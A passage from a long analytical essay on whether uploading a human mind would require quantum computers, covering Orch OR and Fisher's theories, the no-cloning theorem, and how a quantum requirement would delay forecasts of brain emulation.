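This is about 23,000 times lower than the published figure. That figure matches the total length of microtubule, in micrometres, if the whole brain had the stated density (7.1 × 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10¹⁶). So the roadmap may have left out the division by length and the factor of one thirtieth.

For a single entangled system, the correction makes no practical difference, because a classical computer can't track 4 × 10¹¹ strongly entangled qubits any more than it can track 10¹⁶. If each cell is a separate system, however, the correction removes the need for a quantum computer. There would be only about four microtubules per neuron, and four qubits take 16 numbers to describe, so a classical computing cluster could hold the quantum states of all 10¹¹ neurons in about 26 terabytes of memory.

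But four microtubules per neuron is far too few. Hameroff's *Ultimate Computing* (1987) illustrates a small nerve fibre one micrometre wide with about 100 microtubules side by side. The low estimate comes from faulty inputs. If neurons filled only one thirtieth of the brain, each would have a volume of about 470 cubic micrometres, equal to a cube less than 8 micrometres wide, which is too small for many cell bodies, let alone their branches. With a hundred or more qubits in a cell, a full classical simulation is again infeasible unless their entanglement is weak, simple or noisy.

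The choice of one qubit per microtubule is also arbitrary. Hameroff and Penrose place the quantum states in individual tubulins and estimate that one conscious moment requires about 20 billion tubulins. The number of qubits in a quantum brain is therefore uncertain by many powers of ten. The size of the largest entangled group, which matters more, is just as uncertain.

### How far quantum computers have to go

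Engineers count both physical and logical qubits. A physical qubit is a single device, such as a trapped atom or a superconducting circuit, and makes frequent errors. A logical qubit spreads its information across several physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors. In 2024 Google combined 101 physical qubits into one logical qubit that held its information more than twice as long as the best of those physical qubits.

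In November 2025 the company Quantinuum introduced Helios, a quantum computer that has 98 physical qubits and had run 48 logical qubits. Other groups had built larger devices, including an array of 6,100 trapped atoms at Caltech that had not run large computations. The table compares Helios and two companies' 2025 plans with what a quantum brain might need.

| System | Physical qubits | Logical qubits |
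|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum Helios, 2025 | 98 | 48 |
| IBM plan for 2029 | Not compared here | 200 |
| IBM plan for 2033 | Not compared here | 2,000 |
| IonQ plan for 2030 | 2 million | 40,000 to 80,000 |
| One neuron, in the roadmap | | 130,000 |
| One conscious moment in Orch OR | | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Whole brain, recalculated from the roadmap's inputs | | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Whole brain, as published in the roadmap | | 10¹⁶ |

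IonQ's target is much more ambitious than IBM's, but a machine that met it could hold only roughly a third to two thirds of a neuron as the roadmap describes it. A single conscious moment in Orch OR would take 100 million of IBM's planned 2029 machines. Even a hundredfold improvement on the 2025 plans would not close most of these gaps.

An emulation might not need fully corrected qubits, because its errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. But under Orch OR it would still need error correction, even if the brain works without it. At ten million switches a second, a superposition that lasts 25 milliseconds goes through 250,000 steps. A qubit has a good chance of getting through them all without an error only if its error rate is below about one in 250,000 per step. Helios's error rate is far higher, at about one in 1,300 two-qubit operations.

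Fisher's theory could require much less. IBM's planned 200 logical qubits could represent 33 Posner molecules, with six phosphorus spins each. If the brain contained many separate groups of that size and the quantum process in each ended quickly, one quantum computer could simulate them one at a time. But the computer would need enough quantum memory for all the groups at once if they had to keep their quantum states for hours, because it couldn't save those states on an ordinary disk while it simulated other groups.

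### Machines for uncomputable physics

If the brain uses uncomputable physics (claim 4), a quantum computer would not be enough to emulate it, because quantum computers cannot solve uncomputable problems either. The emulation would need a component that physically carries out the unknown process.

In Penrose's theory, that process is the collapse of a superposition by gravity. A suitable device would have to hold enough mass in superposition for the superposition to collapse by itself within milliseconds, and shield it from its surroundings until then. The 20 billion tubulins involved in a conscious moment weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, and the mirror that Penrose and colleagues proposed in 2003 has a similar mass. But the mirror's collapse would have no connection to a person's thoughts. In a working device, inputs from emulated neurons would have to shape each superposition, and the outcome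 of its collapse would have to affect which neurons fire next.

Quantum computers are generally built to keep their states from collapsing. Those states usually displace very little mass, so by Penrose's formula they would take far too long to collapse on their own. If gravity did collapse one of the physical qubits, error correction would reverse the change and erase whatever outcome the uncomputable law had determined.

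Engineers could also build the hardware from the brain's own proteins. In the 1987 chapter reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Hameroff imagined moving a dying person's mind into an array of about 10¹⁵ tubulins, an idea he called science fiction. Genetic engineers would copy the genes for that person's own brain proteins, make the proteins in bulk and let them assemble into connected microtubules. Probes would read the patterns in the person's brain and transfer them to the array. Hameroff expected gravity to limit the array's size, so he suggested putting it in orbit, where several minds might share it.

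The roadmap describes this proposal as quantum, but Hameroff says the book relied entirely on classical processes. In 2009 he wrote that the array idea also applies to quantum processes.

If Orch OR were true, using real microtubules would let engineers exploit the unknown physics without understanding it. But an array of microtubules would lack a brain's wiring, and Hameroff didn't explain how it would reproduce the connections among 86 billion neurons. A commenter in lukeprog's thread suggested assembling a new biological brain with the same connections as the original. That fits claim 4 better, since it would keep both the wiring and the material, but the result would be another living brain rather than an upload in the usual sense.

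### Machines for conscious uploads

If claim 5 is right, and quantum states matter for consciousness but not for behaviour, an ordinary computer could run an upload that acts like the original. Hameroff came close to this view in comments under his 2009 post, where he wrote that consciousness depends on "quantum effects not necessary for intelligence/cognition" and that existing AI systems were intelligent without being conscious. That view is hard to reconcile with Orch OR, in which collapse helps to control behaviour.

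The hardware for a conscious upload would depend on which quantum theory of consciousness was right. In the proposal by Neven and colleagues, experience arises when a superposition forms, so a quantum computer with a suitable entangled state might be enough. That would not be enough under Orch OR, because a conscious moment requires a gravitational collapse. In the discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, the philosopher David Pearce predicts that the relevant brain states last less than a trillionth of a second and exactly match the structure of experience. A machine built on Pearce's theory would have to produce matching states on that timescale, which is very different from keeping qubits stable for long computations.

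One possible design is a hybrid in which a classical computer works out what the neurons do and a quantum device produces a matching state. If the device had no effect on the classical computer, the upload would behave the same whether the device was working or broken, so nobody could tell from that behaviour whether the engineers had succeeded.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Scanning a quantum brain raises a problem that ordinary scanning doesn't. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. This is the no-cloning theorem, and the proof is short. Suppose a machine copies a qubit onto a blank one. It must turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that whatever happens to a superposition follows from what happens to each part. So if the original is (|0⟩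 + |1⟩)/√2, the machine produces

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

But two independent copies of the original would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

These are different states. The machine has entangled the two qubits instead of copying one.

Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields only one bit and destroys the superposition. Approximate copying is possible, but the best machine that works equally well for every state produces copies that match the original with probability 5/6. If someone copied 100 separate qubits this way, the chance of all 100 copies matching would be about one in 80 million.

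The theorem applies only to unknown states. If researchers know how a state was prepared, they can prepare it again as often as they like, which weakens the obstacle for Orch OR. In that theory, ordinary chemical signals set up each superposition, and its collapse leaves the tubulins in one definite arrangement. A scan that recorded the lasting chemical marks and the neurons' wiring could in principle let the copy create new superpositions of the right kind. The person would lose the contents of an unfinished conscious moment, which lasts about 25 milliseconds. According to the roadmap, conventional scanning would already lose more than that, including working memory and other ongoing activity.

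Sandberg and Bostrom say that a need for quantum computation would rule out the scanning methods conceived by 2008. This is probably true of methods that record only cells and synapses, but it is too strong as a general rule. The no-cloning theorem would be a fundamental barrier to scanning only if the brain stored something important in a long-lived quantum state that nobody could prepare again. Fisher's original proposal might meet this condition, since he estimated that nuclear spins could stay entangled for a day.

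### What preservation destroys, and what teleportation could move

Most plans for scanning start by preserving the brain with chemicals or extreme cold. Chemical fixation links proteins into a rigid mesh over minutes or hours. Technicians then typically replace the tissue's water with resin, stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it and image it with an electron microscope. A superposition of tubulins that lasted 25 milliseconds would be gone long before fixation was complete.

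Freezing would also end the protection Fisher's spins depend on, because Posner molecules can't tumble in solid tissue. By Fisher's figures, the spins would then lose their original relationship in about a millisecond instead of a day. Physicists have kept nuclear spins coherent for hours in specially made crystals near absolute zero, but they used carefully chosen magnetic fields and control pulses, which a frozen brain would not have.

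Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state without revealing what it is. Charles Bennett and colleagues described the method in 1993. The sender and receiver first share an entangled pair of qubits. The sender jointly measures the unknown qubit and one half of the pair, then sends the result, one of four possibilities, as two ordinary bits. The receiver uses those bits to choose which of four standard operations to perform on the other half, which leaves it in the unknown qubit's original state. The measurement destroys that state at the sender's end, so there is never a second copy.

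Teleporting the 4 × 10¹¹ qubits recalculated from the roadmap would require the same number of entangled pairs and about 100 gigabytes of ordinary data. The data would be easy to send, but it would be difficult to bring every qubit in a living brain into a controlled interaction with a prepared partner before its state decayed. Physicists have teleported the states of single photons over more than 1,000 kilometres, but nobody has a method for teleporting the states of molecules inside a cell.

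If this method worked, the upload could be moved from one quantum computer to another, but it could not be backed up or run as two copies. Transferring the quantum state from the brain would also erase the original state there.

### Memory after the brain falls silent

Evidence from deep cooling suggests that memory and identity don't depend on fragile states. Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered, even though the cold had temporarily stopped their brain activity. In 1999 the doctor Anna Bågenholm spent about 80 minutes trapped under ice in Norway. Her heart stopped and her body cooled to 13.7°C, but she recovered and returned to hospital work.

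Surgeons deliberately produce a similar state during some operations on the aorta. They cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, typically near 18°C, and then halt the circulation, often for up to about half an hour. The procedure can injure the brain, but many patients wake with their memories and personality intact, so whatever stores those memories must survive without any neurons firing.

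This is strong evidence that memories are not stored in ongoing activity, including a continuous series of microtubule collapses, but it is much weaker evidence against Fisher's theory. A brain at 18°C is still liquid, so Posner molecules would keep tumbling, and spins that could last a day would easily survive half an hour.

Freezing is a better test of that possibility. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that nematode worms trained to recognise a smell still remembered it after being cooled in liquid nitrogen and revived. At that temperature the molecules can't tumble, so by Fisher's own figures the spins should have lost their relationship almost at once. These worms have only about 300 neurons, and human memory could work differently. But the result shows that at least one kind of animal memory survives a treatment that should destroy both quantum states that theorists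 have proposed most seriously.

Deep cooling doesn't rule out that the brain uses quantum states while it is active. A computer keeps its files when switched off, whatever kind of processor it has. An upload could therefore need quantum hardware to run even if an ordinary scan captured everything the person remembered.

### Minds that nobody can copy exactly

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether quantum mechanics could prevent anyone from copying a mind, even if the brain is not a quantum computer. The idea requires only that microscopic quantum details sometimes affect what a person does, for example by opening an ion channel and so changing when a neuron fires. It doesn't require long-lived superpositions in neurons. If those details matter and the no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from reading them, nobody could make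 a copy accurate enough to predict the person's choices.

Aaronson speculates that some quantum states left over from the early universe, which he calls "freebits", are so unpredictable that nobody could assign even probabilities to them. He proposes them because ordinary quantum randomness would still let a forecaster calculate the odds of each choice. Particles of light that reach the brain's surroundings might carry freebits, and chaotic processes in the brain might amplify their effects. Aaronson presents this only as a possibility.

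The hardware and scanning requirements depend largely on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a clean digital abstraction layer, a level of description that contains everything relevant to the mind and that a scanner could read without disturbing it. All emulation plans assume something similar, called scale separation. If neurons and synapses form such a layer, the quantum details beneath them are noise, which can differ in a copy without making the copy worse.

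Aaronson also considers the objection that an AI program could take its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. The combined system would be as hard to predict as the gerbil, but that hardly seems to give the program free will. Aaronson replies that an engineer could replace the gerbil with a random number generator without affecting the program's intelligence. He suggests that the unpredictable part of a brain may be impossible to separate so cleanly from the rest.

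Even if Aaronson's speculation is right, it doesn't rule out uploads by the roadmap's weaker standard, under which a copy need only do things the original might have done. It would rule out using an upload to predict exactly what the living person will do next. It would also trouble people who think survival requires an exact copy. Kuhn, in *Virtual Immortality*, allows that quantum indeterminacy might make perfect duplication impossible, but doesn't consider this a relevant obstacle to uploading. People's brains change at the molecular level from one second to the next, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them someone else.

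## How a quantum requirement would change the date of uploads

Forecasts of whole brain emulation nearly always assume that the brain is quantum only in the sense that all chemistry is (claim 1). Even on that assumption, recent estimates for a human brain range from a few decades to about a century. A quantum requirement could delay uploads further, but how much depends on which claim is true and whether the computer would otherwise have been the last necessary technology to be ready.

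### Forecasts that assume a classical brain

In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* described human emulation as "likely a few decades away". It forecast full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years.

Neuroscientists as a group seem to expect slower progress. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, some of whom study how the brain stores memories. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The median respondent therefore expected a worm emulation at least ten years after the Allen Institute expects one of a fruit fly, which has far more neurons.

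The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. Schons mentions a common complaint from critics that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. If the fly and zebrafish projects succeed by 2034, the survey's later dates will also look too pessimistic.

The survey also found that 70.5% of respondents think the pattern and strength of connections between neurons mainly maintain long-term memories. But the median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. Many neuroscientists therefore doubt the usual plan for reasons unrelated to quantum physics.

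The main obstacle now is data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a longer report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a fairly simple human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. The supercomputer El Capitan has enough memory but about a fifth of the speed, and some AI clusters are faster at low precision. Moving data between chips is still a problem. One human-scale simulation on about 14,000 graphics processors ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

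The measurements are much further behind. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the computer's tracing of each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate that imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

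The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. A three-page overview, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion. The overview suggests that in "about a decade or more" governments and companies might form a coalition to emulate a human brain. The project would only start then, so this is consistent with the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades.

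A complete wiring map would not be enough to emulate a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever be able to record every neuron in a living human brain. Modellers would therefore have to infer each cell's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned from small animals. No one has yet shown that this works for a whole brain, which is the main reason any date for human emulation is uncertain.

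### Whether AI will shorten the path

Forecasts for AI have changed much faster than forecasts for emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that on the prediction website Metaculus, the median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 to 2033 between January 2022 and June 2025. If AI systems do most scientific research by the late 2030s, an emulation forecast that assumes humans will do it could be decades too late.

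AI has already helped with one bottleneck. On key measures, the newest tracing software makes about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods, which greatly reduces the checking people have to do. AI could also design better microscopes and find the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour.

Automation can't remove the physical work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that fixing, staining and otherwise preparing the tissue takes at least several weeks, however much of the process is automated. After that, the time depends on how many machines are running, and somebody has to build those machines. Experiments on learning in live animals also take as long as the animals take to learn.

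X-ray imaging suggests how quickly faster machines could scan a brain. A collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. At its next target speed, the scan would take about ten weeks. But these scans are too coarse to reveal synapses, and nobody has shown that X-rays can image synapses at anything like that speed.

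*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that emulation has different bottlenecks from machine learning, so progress in one may not carry over to the other. AI is still a good reason to give more weight to early dates than the survey does, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more. AI would probably also shorten the delays from a quantum requirement, except those that come from the laws of physics.

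### The Oxford forecasts of 2008 and 2014

The 2008 roadmap based its dates on the price of computing. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a human brain model would need, then extended past price trends to find when a project could afford that much. In the trends they used, the price fell tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

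| Level of emulation | Operations per second | Affordable date, ordinary computers | Affordable date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |
| 11. Quantum | Not estimated | No date | No date |

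The roadmap labels both columns as dates for a $1 million machine, but the supercomputer column starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million. For $1 million, those dates should be about seven years later. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. They thought the most likely constraints were computing power and money for scanning facilities, but by 2025 computing power ranked lower among the constraints.

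Other predictions from that period were too early. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project's attempt to simulate rodent cortex, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. Schons notes that several of the project's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the roadmap's single dates with probabilities. The model runs 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one it draws a random level of detail, usually close to level 5, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a future path for computing prices and dates on which scanning and neuroscience become good enough. Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is met:

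T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Of the model's futures where emulation arrives, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits the 2064 figure to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from this model.) Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

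These dates depend heavily on the assumed path of computing prices. The main version fits S-shaped curves, in which progress speeds up and later levels off. When Sandberg fitted steady exponential growth instead, the median moved to 2115, and an older set of price data moved it to 2059. Sandberg says to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because the inputs are mostly his own guesses.

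### The delay if microtubules compute classically

Claim 2, that microtubules process information classically, would raise the amount of computing an emulation needs. A level 5 model takes 10²² operations a second, and Tuszynski's estimate for a brain with computing microtubules is 10²⁸, a difference of six factors of ten. The roadmap's method gives a delay of 22 years if each tenfold increase in computing takes 3.7 years, or 38 years if each takes 6.4.

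Both rates can now be checked against almost two decades of later prices. Roadrunner delivered about 10 million operations a second per dollar. El Capitan, which became the top-ranked supercomputer in late 2024, delivers about 3 billion if it cost $600 million, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for such machines. That is a tenfold improvement every six to seven years, close to the roadmap's slower rate.

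AI chips have improved slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would take about 35 years, or 27 to 45 years given the uncertainty in the growth rate (36% to 66% a year). Three years is a short record, and longer ones show slower improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists earlier estimates of 7.7 years per tenfold improvement for ordinary processors and 14.7 years for graphics chips, which would make the delay 46 or 88 years.

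The delay is shorter if microtubules do less computing than Tuszynski supposed. The table uses the estimates from the previous section.

| Estimate of the brain's computing | Factors of ten above 10²² | Delay at 3.7 years each | Delay at 5.8 years each | Delay at 6.4 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (Hameroff, 1987) | 2 | 7 years | 12 years | 13 years |
| 9 × 10²⁴ (Hameroff, 2009) | 3 | 11 years | 17 years | 19 years |
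| 9 × 10²⁶ (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) | 5 | 18 years | 29 years | 32 years |
| 10²⁸ (Tuszynski, 2006) | 6 | 22 years | 35 years | 38 years |

All of these delays are in when the computer becomes affordable. They would delay uploads by the same amount only if the computer would have been the last requirement met even without quantum computation. By Epoch AI's figures, $1 billion at the end of 2025 bought AI chips with a combined peak of about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, the same money will buy 10²² operations a second in the late 2030s and 10²⁸ in the early 2070s. Both dates are too early, because real simulations run well below peak speed and need more than chips, but the gap between them stays about the same.

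Suppose scanning and neuroscience are ready in 2060. A level 5 computer would have been available for about twenty years by then, but the larger one would still be about twelve years away. Uploads would be delayed by twelve years, even though the computer was delayed by 35. If scanning and neuroscience took until 2125, the survey's median date, claim 2 would not delay uploads through computing.

A quantum requirement might still delay uploads if scanners had to read chemical marks on individual tubulins. We can't predict from price trends when scanners will be able to do this.

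Energy use also limits how far the price trend can be extended. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts. At the same efficiency, 10²² operations a second would take about a third of the electricity the United States generates, and 10²⁸ would take about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips will get more efficient, but if each operation erased 100 bits at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, 10²⁸ operations a second would still use three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. The only way around that minimum is reversible logic, which engineers have not made practical on a large scale. In a fifth of the futures in Sandberg's model, hardware never becomes good enough, and claim 2 would make that outcome more likely.

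### The delay if the brain needs a quantum computer

If the brain gains from real quantum computation (claim 3), an emulation might have to wait for a large quantum computer. As with claim 2, this would delay uploads only if the quantum computer took longer to develop than the scanning and neuroscience.

IBM aims to increase the number of logical qubits tenfold between 2029 and 2033, to 2,000. At that pace, a machine with the 20 billion qubits that one conscious moment might need in Orch OR would arrive around 2061, three years before the median date in Sandberg's model. This estimate is too rough to be a forecast because it extends one company's plan by seven more factors of ten. Still, if scanning takes decades anyway, quantum computers could be ready in time. If Fisher's theory is right and the brain's entangled groups are small, the machines might be ready much sooner.

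The delay to neuroscience could be longer. Researchers would have to identify the brain's qubits and work out how they interact with neurons before writing the software. They would also have to revise much of the existing work on classical neuron models. In Sandberg's model, neuroscience is the hardest of the three requirements to predict, even for a classical brain. Researchers have no record of similar discoveries from which to estimate how long this one would take.

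If the no-cloning theorem ruled out copying the quantum states that make someone a particular person, uploading could be impossible at any date. Engineers might still emulate a generic human brain with typical quantum states, but this would not be an upload because it would not reproduce a particular person.

A need to scan quantum states would matter most to people whose brains are already in storage. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes an influential proposal by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth to revive preserved people by slicing, imaging and emulating their brains. A later breakthrough in quantum scanning would not help someone whose quantum states had decayed during preservation. But if the brain uses only short-lived quantum states that it can recreate from its ordinary structure, a preserved brain could be kept until a quantum computer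 was ready as easily as for a classical one.

### Uncomputable physics and conscious uploads

Nobody can estimate how long claim 4 would delay uploads. Physicists would first have to find a law of nature that no computer can simulate, then show that the brain uses it, and then build a device that uses it in the same way. Past progress doesn't show how long the first step would take. Penrose's uncomputable law would have to come from a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, which physicists have been trying to find since the 1930s. Faster computers wouldn't shorten the wait, though AI systems that are good at theoretical physics might.

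Sandberg's model excludes this possibility by assuming there is some way to turn a scan into a working model. He writes that if brains are not computable, "clearly no WBE will be forthcoming" (WBE is whole brain emulation). He adds that nobody can estimate the probability of this, and that it doesn't change the date of emulation if emulation is possible. Both points are reasonable, but 2064 is therefore only an estimate of when emulation will arrive if it is possible, and many people who quote it have a broader question in mind.

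A weaker version of claim 4 is that the uncomputable process only occasionally changes what a person does. In that case, a classical upload might work well enough for most purposes, and it would arrive on the ordinary schedule. Only a copy that matched the original in every ability would be delayed.

If claim 5 is right, and quantum states matter for consciousness but not for behaviour, a classical computer could still run a working emulation, so the date of the first one would not change. The first conscious upload would have to wait for a device with the right quantum states and a theory of which states those are.

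Claim 5 could still delay uploads indirectly by reducing funding. Some of the people most interested in uploading hope to survive by it, and they would have less reason to pay for copies that feel nothing. Many already have doubts. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites a survey in which only about half of cryonicists, people who plan to have their bodies or brains preserved after death, felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. But most current researchers want brain models to study disease and how the brain works, which doesn't require the models to be conscious.

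### How a small probability changes a forecast

People who think a quantum requirement is unlikely still need some way to include it in a forecast. One simple method is to divide the future into two cases. With probability p, the requirement is real and pushes uploads past the horizon, meaning later than any date the forecast covers. Otherwise the ordinary forecast applies. If F(t) is the ordinary chance of uploads by year t, the new chance is

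(1 − p) × F(t)

The new median is the year when (1 − p)F(t) reaches 50%, which is when F(t) reaches 0.5/(1 − p). The table applies this to Sandberg's quartiles of 2053, 2064 and 2080, using a straight line between the last two. The values of p are illustrative, not estimates of how likely a quantum brain is.

| Chance that a quantum requirement pushes uploads past the horizon | Median date | Chance of uploads by 2080 |
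|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2064 | 75% |
| 2% | Less than a year later | 73.5% |
| 10% | About 2068 | 67.5% |
| 20% | About 2072 | 60% |
| 33% | About 2080 | 50% |
| 50% or more | None | 37.5% or less |

A 2% chance that brain emulation needs quantum computation hardly changes the median date, so a forecaster who takes the roadmap's "very unlikely" to mean 2% could ignore it. A 20% chance moves the median by eight years, which is noticeable but far less than the 51 years that separate Sandberg's S-shaped and exponential price curves. Unless the chance is well above 20%, a forecaster would therefore improve the date more by studying the future price of computing than by studying quantum biology.

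The length of the delay has little effect on the median date. If there were a 20% chance that the requirement is real, the median would be about 2071 with a 30-year delay and 2072 with an indefinite one. The two dates are close because even a 30-year delay would push most of the possible arrival dates past the median. The length of the delay matters much more for whether uploads will ever exist, which the median doesn't measure.

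Sandberg's quartiles also leave out the 20% of futures in which hardware never becomes good enough. Counting those futures as failures moves the median to about 2072, just as a 20% quantum risk would. Adding a separate 2% quantum risk would then delay the median by a little under a year, while adding a separate 20% risk instead would push it past 2080.

The same adjustment is harder to make to the neuroscientists' median of 2125. Respondents who suspected that the brain depends on unknown physics may already have given later dates for that reason, so applying the formula could count the same doubt twice.
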